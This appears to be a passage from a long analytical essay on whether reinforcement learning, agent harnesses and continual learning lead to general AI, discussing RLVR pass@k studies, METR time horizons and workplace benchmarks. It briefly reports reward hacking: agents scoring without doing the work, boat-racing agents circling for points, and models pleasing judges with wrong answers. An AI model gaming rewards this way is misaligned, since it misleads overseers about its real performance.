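| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as its base model to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts. This can happen if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. On a set of 30 competition problems, a trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved.

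Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On a set of school maths questions, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result. They concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. A program learning Go can discover new strategies by trial and error, but a language model has vastly more possible outputs to search, and most responses very unlike its usual ones are nonsense and earn no reward.

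This is good evidence about the training they studied, but their claim that the trained models' reasoning paths all exist in the base models goes further than the data. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the controlled run lasted only 450 steps. The best-known contrary case is ProRL (2025), by Liu and colleagues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe their own run of 7,400 steps as 3.5 times longer than ProRL's, which implies about 2,100 steps. Steps vary in size between experiments, but ProRL evidently trained for much longer than the controlled run. Cheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can broaden the range of problems a model solves, particularly where the model initially performed poorly.

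Cheng and colleagues' results support both sides. After RLVR on mathematics, pass@1,024 fell on most maths tests. On a task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. They also classified the strategies that one model used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its responses followed one that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. However, a strategy that the base model uses 4% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts more than half the time, so some of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than absent from it.

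*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that RLVR could, in practice, give a model new abilities by making it more reliable at the simpler steps that make up a complex solution. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as they did for tokens in the previous section. A base model that gets each of ten steps right 40% of the time has only a 3% chance of solving the whole problem in 256 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem on its first attempt 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

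Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour RLVR has to change to raise its accuracy. They had the base model write each solution but used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two preferred different next tokens. On 120 competition problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. The base model could evidently write most of a successful solution once steered, although each borrowed token also affected everything written afterwards. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%, so RLVR had reduced the variety of the model's attempts more than was needed for its accuracy.

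Worked solutions from a teacher can extend the range of problems a model solves more clearly than RLVR alone. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a few of the teacher's solutions, and then applied RLVR. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the most capable model has no stronger model to act as its teacher.

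The evidence suggests that short RLVR training on mathematics mostly makes existing ability more reliable. RLVR can also extend what a model can do in practice when a task combines skills the model already has, or when the model starts with a low but non-zero success rate. How far RLVR can extend ability is unknown, because the published comparisons use small models and an ability too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts is hard to distinguish from one that is absent.

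### What more training buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying how gains grow with RLVR compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen maths problems that a model solves:

> *R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*]

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling and *C* is the training compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *A* is 61%, *C*_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. The model then reaches about 46% at 2,000 GPU-hours, 58% at 20,000 and 61% at 200,000, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 points and the second adds less than 3.

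In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but it extrapolates only twofold, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of these forecasts varies with the training data and the subject tested.

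The ceiling for reinforcement learning can change. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. A plateau may therefore reflect a poor training method or a weak base model, and researchers can't use the curve to predict where better methods would eventually stop helping.

Toby Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning will become prohibitively expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started from so little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according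 to Khatri and colleagues. Increasing that about 27 times would make the two equal, and another tenfold increase would cost as much as ten pretraining runs. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that extra inference is often cheaper than extra training when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. But it notes that there is little data on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, that methods have probably improved since the models Ord analysed, and that training can enable a model to do some tasks that no amount of inference would. It also argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach,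 Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found such a fall on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but adds that much of the progress at the top has required more expensive models.

Rising bills also don't prove that models need more computation for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now complete larger tasks, which would cost more even if efficiency stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates that, for tasks leading models complete half the time, using the models costs roughly 3% as much as human labour, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Ord's ratio is a serious reason for concern about reinforcement learning with the methods of 2024 and 2025, but it is weak evidence that AI work will become unaffordable.

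### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath provides the most impressive evidence of what models can do on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI introduced its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved two or three of them (about 5%). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing about one.

Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the errors can explain little of the rise. Even if every correct answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a score of 5% would correspond to a true success rate of about 9%.

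A system that had learned only to imitate familiar exercises would be unlikely to solve almost every Tier 4 problem. The result also makes it hard to argue that the largest models reach the limits Yue and colleagues found in small models at a similar level of difficulty. It does not prove that RLVR creates new ability, because Astra's base model may also have been much better than those of its predecessors. Researchers would need pass@*k* results for Astra before and after RLVR to separate the two explanations.

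The FrontierMath score is evidence only about mathematics, and only about part of it. Somebody else chose each question, stated it precisely and knew that it had a definite answer. A mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking and invent useful concepts, and neither skill can be checked against an answer key. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, which is a reason to want independent tests, but these limits would apply whoever had funded it.

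### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a much less favourable assessment, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

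In experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, even with equal inference compute, which suggests that repeated sampling alone could not replace the training. On harder puzzles, both kinds of model scored nearly zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers took these results as a sign of possible "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

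Critics blamed the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a long list of moves doesn't necessarily require much difficult thinking. It also reports, from preliminary tests, that models did very well with 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the original puzzles were mathematically impossible versions of River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together.

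Apple's revised paper drops the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the main result still holds. With eight disks, models typically made their first error at around move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues consider the programming test uninformative because code for the Tower of Hanoi is widely available and probably in the training data.

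A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. But this cannot explain the River Crossing failures, since the same model would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time. Those failures are the best remaining evidence in the paper, and they show that reasoning models of early 2025 could fail at short planning problems. The programming results show that a model may know a method but be unable to carry out the steps reliably itself.

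Neither finding establishes a permanent barrier. GPT-6 Astra, using its developer's memory software, achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires planning under unfamiliar rules. Apple's results now matter mostly as a warning against inferring general reasoning from mathematics scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but made only about four in River Crossing before breaking a rule.

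### Work that no program can check

Most paid work has no single correct answer to check a result against. A legal strategy or a hiring decision can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and its results may take years to appear. Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

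Developers can fall back on human judgement, as in preference tuning, but a model may learn to satisfy the judge without doing the job well. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents in a boat-racing game earned points by hitting targets, so they drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A model could similarly earn a high grade from a human by writing a persuasive but wrong business plan.

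RLVR might avoid this problem if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues offer some of the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. They trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tests in other subjects one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all its other skills. They attribute these results to RLVR changing which strategies a model prefers, which helps on a new task if those strategies suit it and hurts if the training has suppressed the ones the task needs.

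Even those other subjects had scorable tests, so the results are weak evidence about work that only an expert can assess. A program can check parts of some of that work, such as whether accounts balance or whether a quotation matches its source. RLVR could make a model dependable at those parts while leaving its judgement about the rest unchanged. To test this directly, researchers could give the same professional assignments to a model before and after RLVR on checkable tasks alone, and have experts grade the results without knowing which version produced them. They would need to test several base models, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same training.

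## Do tools and agent software make a general worker?

People who see agents as a route to AGI think models already have most of the knowledge and skills that office work requires, and mainly lack a way to apply them over a long job. If so, a model that can plan, use tools, check its results and keep going for days could do almost anything a person does at a computer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave early support for the premise, reporting that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

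### One job, step by step

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent why revenue in northern Europe fell in September. The run might go like this:

1. The model plans to fetch the sales records, compare September with August and look for a cause.
2. It gets the records by querying the company's database.
3. The model writes a short program to add up the sales. It overlooks that the Danish figures are in kroner and the rest in euros, so Danish sales count about seven times too heavily.
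4. A small dip in Denmark now looks like the main reason for the fall. The model searches the company's messages for trouble in Denmark and finds a delayed shipment.
5. The model drafts an explanation, checks it against the totals from step 3, finds that they agree, and delivers it.

The only mistake is in step 3, but every later step depends on it. The search in step 4 turns up a plausible explanation for the wrong result, and the final check misses the error because it uses the same wrong totals. An employee who knew that Denmark was a small market would probably have noticed the mistake.

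If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its steps, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 50-step job 36% of the time and a 200-step job 2% of the time. If it catches and repairs four in five mistakes, those figures rise to 82% and 45%. Recovery therefore matters at least as much as avoiding mistakes, and METR's researchers credited much of agents' early progress to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. However, the calculation assumes that checks are independent of the errors they are supposed to catch, which is often untrue when the same model does the work and the checking.

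Better harnesses can help a lot, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* cites research by Cursor, which sells a coding harness, in which one model scored 46% with one harness and 80% with another. Such a result means that the model had ability it could not use with the weaker harness. But no harness can retrieve what a company never wrote down, such as how its sales manager defines northern Europe.

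### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for this route comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people would need, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

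METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks taken from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter ones. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. A long task must also be hard to divide into smaller ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complicated system can count as a long task if each repair exposes the next fault.

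METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

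The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it obtained the score without doing the work, known as reward hacking, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

> *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success, *h* is its 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For *p* to be 80%, β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. The two horizons are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4.

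That slope is shallow. Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal error for every minute the task would take a human. The table compares the two models, with the 50% horizon set at 289 minutes in both.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's fit | Success with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
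| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

According to METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than it would if its chance of failing were the same for every minute of work. This is likely because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed.

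The slope also means that the horizon shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. Extrapolating the fit for Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should pay more attention to the 80% horizon than to the headline one.

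### A fast trend, and a test that ran out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. Doubling times depend on both the tasks and the starting year:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
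|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row of the last column reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. Changing the tasks affected individual models' results more than it affected the long-run trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

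Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take almost five more doublings, or about 14 months at the fastest rate in the table and over two and a half years at the slowest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in these times as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%.

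Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration since then may come from using human time to measure difficulty. This can't explain the growth from one hour to many, where difficulty did rise fairly steadily.

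By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from producing extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to about 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too cautious.

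The interval is so wide because estimating the upper end of the curve requires failures. Suppose an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite contains hardly anything longer. The 50% horizon would be 44 hours with a slope of 0.4 and 20 hours with a slope of 0.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard those figures as robust either.

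*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update that METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that these capabilities are growing quickly and "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

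### From software to everything else

An argument from the time horizon to AGI has to assume that software represents other cognitive work, or at least that progress in other work will follow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software could have one of less than a minute elsewhere.

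Such a gap is only a delay if the slower areas keep doubling too. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a slower area would take a little over three years to reach the faster one's current level. But reinforcement learning has helped most where a program can check the answer, and there is hardly any trend to extrapolate for work that no program can check.

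The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: no other people or agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The first criticism goes too far, because an agent that fails clean, well-specified tasks would surely fail messy ones, and progress on the clean ones removes that obstacle. But Witkin is right that success on them isn't enough. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic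 tests.

Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points for each month are too few to fit a curve properly, and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands. Still, the pattern suggests agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

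*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes a similar argument from the same figures. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate these by factors of 33 and 41. However, the 80% horizon that METR actually measured for Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Some of that difference comes from whose time each organisation counts, since an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than the general programmers on whom METR bases its estimates. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly exceed those on real work, but weaker performance may account for much less than a 33-fold difference.

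Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI estimated the success of its own agents. Its researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so these figures could change simply because they started delegating harder ones.

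### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, built in 2025, tests models on work that people are paid to do. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a person's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the person's in about 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

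The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared about a month after GDPval and produced a very different result. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and small games, which took people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed on six projects (2.5%).

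Both tests used human judges and real examples of work, and assessed systems from the same few months. But a GDPval task supplies the relevant files and requires one piece of work, usually a document. A freelance project may require several files that fit together, often with images, video or three-dimensional models that the agent has to inspect for faults. The low score is evidence about the agents of 2025, but only weak evidence about those of late 2026. The contrast between the tests still shows how much an estimate of "professional work" can depend on which work the designers chose.

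OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra. If the test is sound, that is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional. Outsiders also cannot run the test.

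OSWorld tests the narrower skill of operating a computer. A team led from the University of Hong Kong built the original in 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary applications, and scripts check the resulting files and settings. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12%. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the newer OSWorld 2.0, but this doesn't show that the model matches people, because the human score comes from a different set of tasks.

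Under some scoring rules, a model can score well without producing usable work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, using a measure that gives partial credit. Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. On such a measure, a model that completes nine-tenths of every assignment could score 90% without finishing any of them. OpenAI also reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a financial analysis test run by the company Artificial Analysis. This stricter measure is closer to what an employer needs to know before it stops having a person check the work.

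One of the most direct recent tests counts against the claim that agents are general workers. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from the organisation's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch set both the tasks and the standard, and one research organisation is a small sample of workplaces. But its staff know what their work is for, and most benchmarks lack that knowledge.

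### More code, few more products

If agents were general workers, their effects should appear in the work organisations complete. The best evidence on this comes from software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adoption greatly sped up development, but only temporarily. The code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic quality checks, and these effects lasted. The study found that the decline in quality contributed to the later slowdown.

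Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more of the process, from writing code to downloads of the finished product. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding activity and releases is roughly what one would expect if writing code is a minority of the work. If coding takes 30% of the effort behind a release, making it instantaneous would allow at most 43% more releases, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it was ready.

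Checking the agent's work also reduces the time saved. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, as in OpenAI's October figures. If a person needs half an hour to check the result and redoes the whole task when it is wrong, the average human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves nearly a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Checking can easily take that long, because agents' work may look complete but still contain mistakes that need substantial correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes.

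The same calculation shows why the effect on finished work could grow quickly. With a 90% success rate and a half-hour check, the average human time would fall to 0.8 hours. Companies may also reorganise work so that agents do more of the testing and coordination, which the studies of software projects could not yet observe. The lack of extra downloads is harder to fix with a better agent, because the additional releases may have been minor or users may not have needed more software.

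## Can a trained model keep learning?

Finishing a job doesn't change an agent's underlying model, so whatever the agent worked out is lost unless the harness saves it. Many researchers think agents will make poor colleagues until they can keep what they learn. This ability is called continual learning, and GPT-5 scored zero on a closely related ability in the psychometric definition of AGI.

### A new employee's first six months

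A company that publishes videos hires an editor. Her first video needs ten corrections, and the number falls by a fifth each month as she learns what the company and its audience like. A model doing the same job starts with six corrections per video and stays there:

| Corrections per video | Start | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New editor | 10 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
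| Fixed model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could score higher than a new employee on a first-day test and still be the worse choice for the job.

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument from his own work in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what worked. A model also improved within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks but not whole jobs.

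This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, although nobody offered this as an easy-to-use product. He also thought that something other than the inability to keep learning held agents back in most useful work, since they could not yet match a software engineer given three hours. This objection has weakened as agents' time horizons have grown, and whether agents improve from one job to the next matters more as they get better at single jobs.

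*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, makes a stronger claim. Its original title called the abilities of trained models "frozen skills". The argument runs:

1. When people have a skill, they can adapt it as circumstances change.
2. A trained model's skills are fixed, and it needs enormous amounts of data to acquire new ones.
3. Nearly all occupations keep changing.
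4. So a model could have any number of skills and still lack general intelligence.

The post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even if a professional player needed 23 years of practice, a deliberate overestimate, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. Some leading players suspect that its win rate stopped rising because it kept meeting the same few opponents, who learned how to beat it.

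Step 2 is the weakest part when applied to today's large models. AlphaStar knew only one game, whereas a large model brings broad knowledge to a new task. With its developer's memory software, GPT-6 Astra learned almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as people did. A large model can evidently learn some new things quickly while they remain in its context. It is less clear whether it can retain them afterwards, or accumulate hundreds over a year.

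### How much practice people and machines need

Learning to drive is another popular comparison. The writer of a Transformer article qualified in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road mileage alone is about 130,000 times larger. But a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, and Waymo's total includes ordinary trips that may have taught its system little. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people might not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world, which does not include predicting how a protein folds.

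Greenblatt compares computation instead. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much from each example and operation as the best human learners do should become vastly superhuman in such a run. Current models must therefore learn much less efficiently, though the estimate for the brain is rough.

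A developer can afford inefficient learning when it trains a model once and sells it to millions of people. Inefficiency is a much bigger problem when a model must learn on the job, because a company may have only a few hundred examples of the work it wants done and can't produce a thousand times more.

### Why new training can erase old knowledge

Continuing to train the model on each day's work, the obvious remedy, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. This can happen even in a network with two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. With both weights at 5, the network correctly outputs 10 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to output 0 for (1, 0), only the first weight changes, because the second input is zero. That weight falls to 0, which makes the new output correct but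 changes the output for (1, 1) from 10 to 5.

Weights of 0 and 10 would have given both correct answers, so the network could have stored both facts. But nothing in the new training preserved the old one. Replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones, would fix this. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks over 35 years ago. In people, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons with relatively little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. The article calls forgetting no less inevitable in modern language models than in tiny networks. That seems too strong, because post-training changes a model's weights without erasing most of what it learned in pretraining. How much a model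 forgets depends on the size of the weight changes and the mix of training data, and the risk increases over many successive updates.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He points to continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units. The algorithm mainly prevents a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so his claim about forgetting needs separate evidence.

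### Longer context and written notes

The simplest way to avoid overwriting a model's weights is to leave them unchanged and keep everything in the context window. The model can then use past corrections as examples, and there is no need to decide in advance which ones matter. But standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. A model may also fail to find the information it needs in a long text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer trained from scratch for the study answered several questions about facts hidden in a text with 59% accuracy at 4,000 tokens and 30% at 16,000. Leading commercial models can handle far longer texts, but the record of a year's work would still not fit in their context windows.

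A harness can summarise old material to make room in the model's context. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for it. But summarising and keeping the model's earlier reasoning together nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. These results suggest that a summary can preserve the rules of a small game better than the reasons behind a large program.

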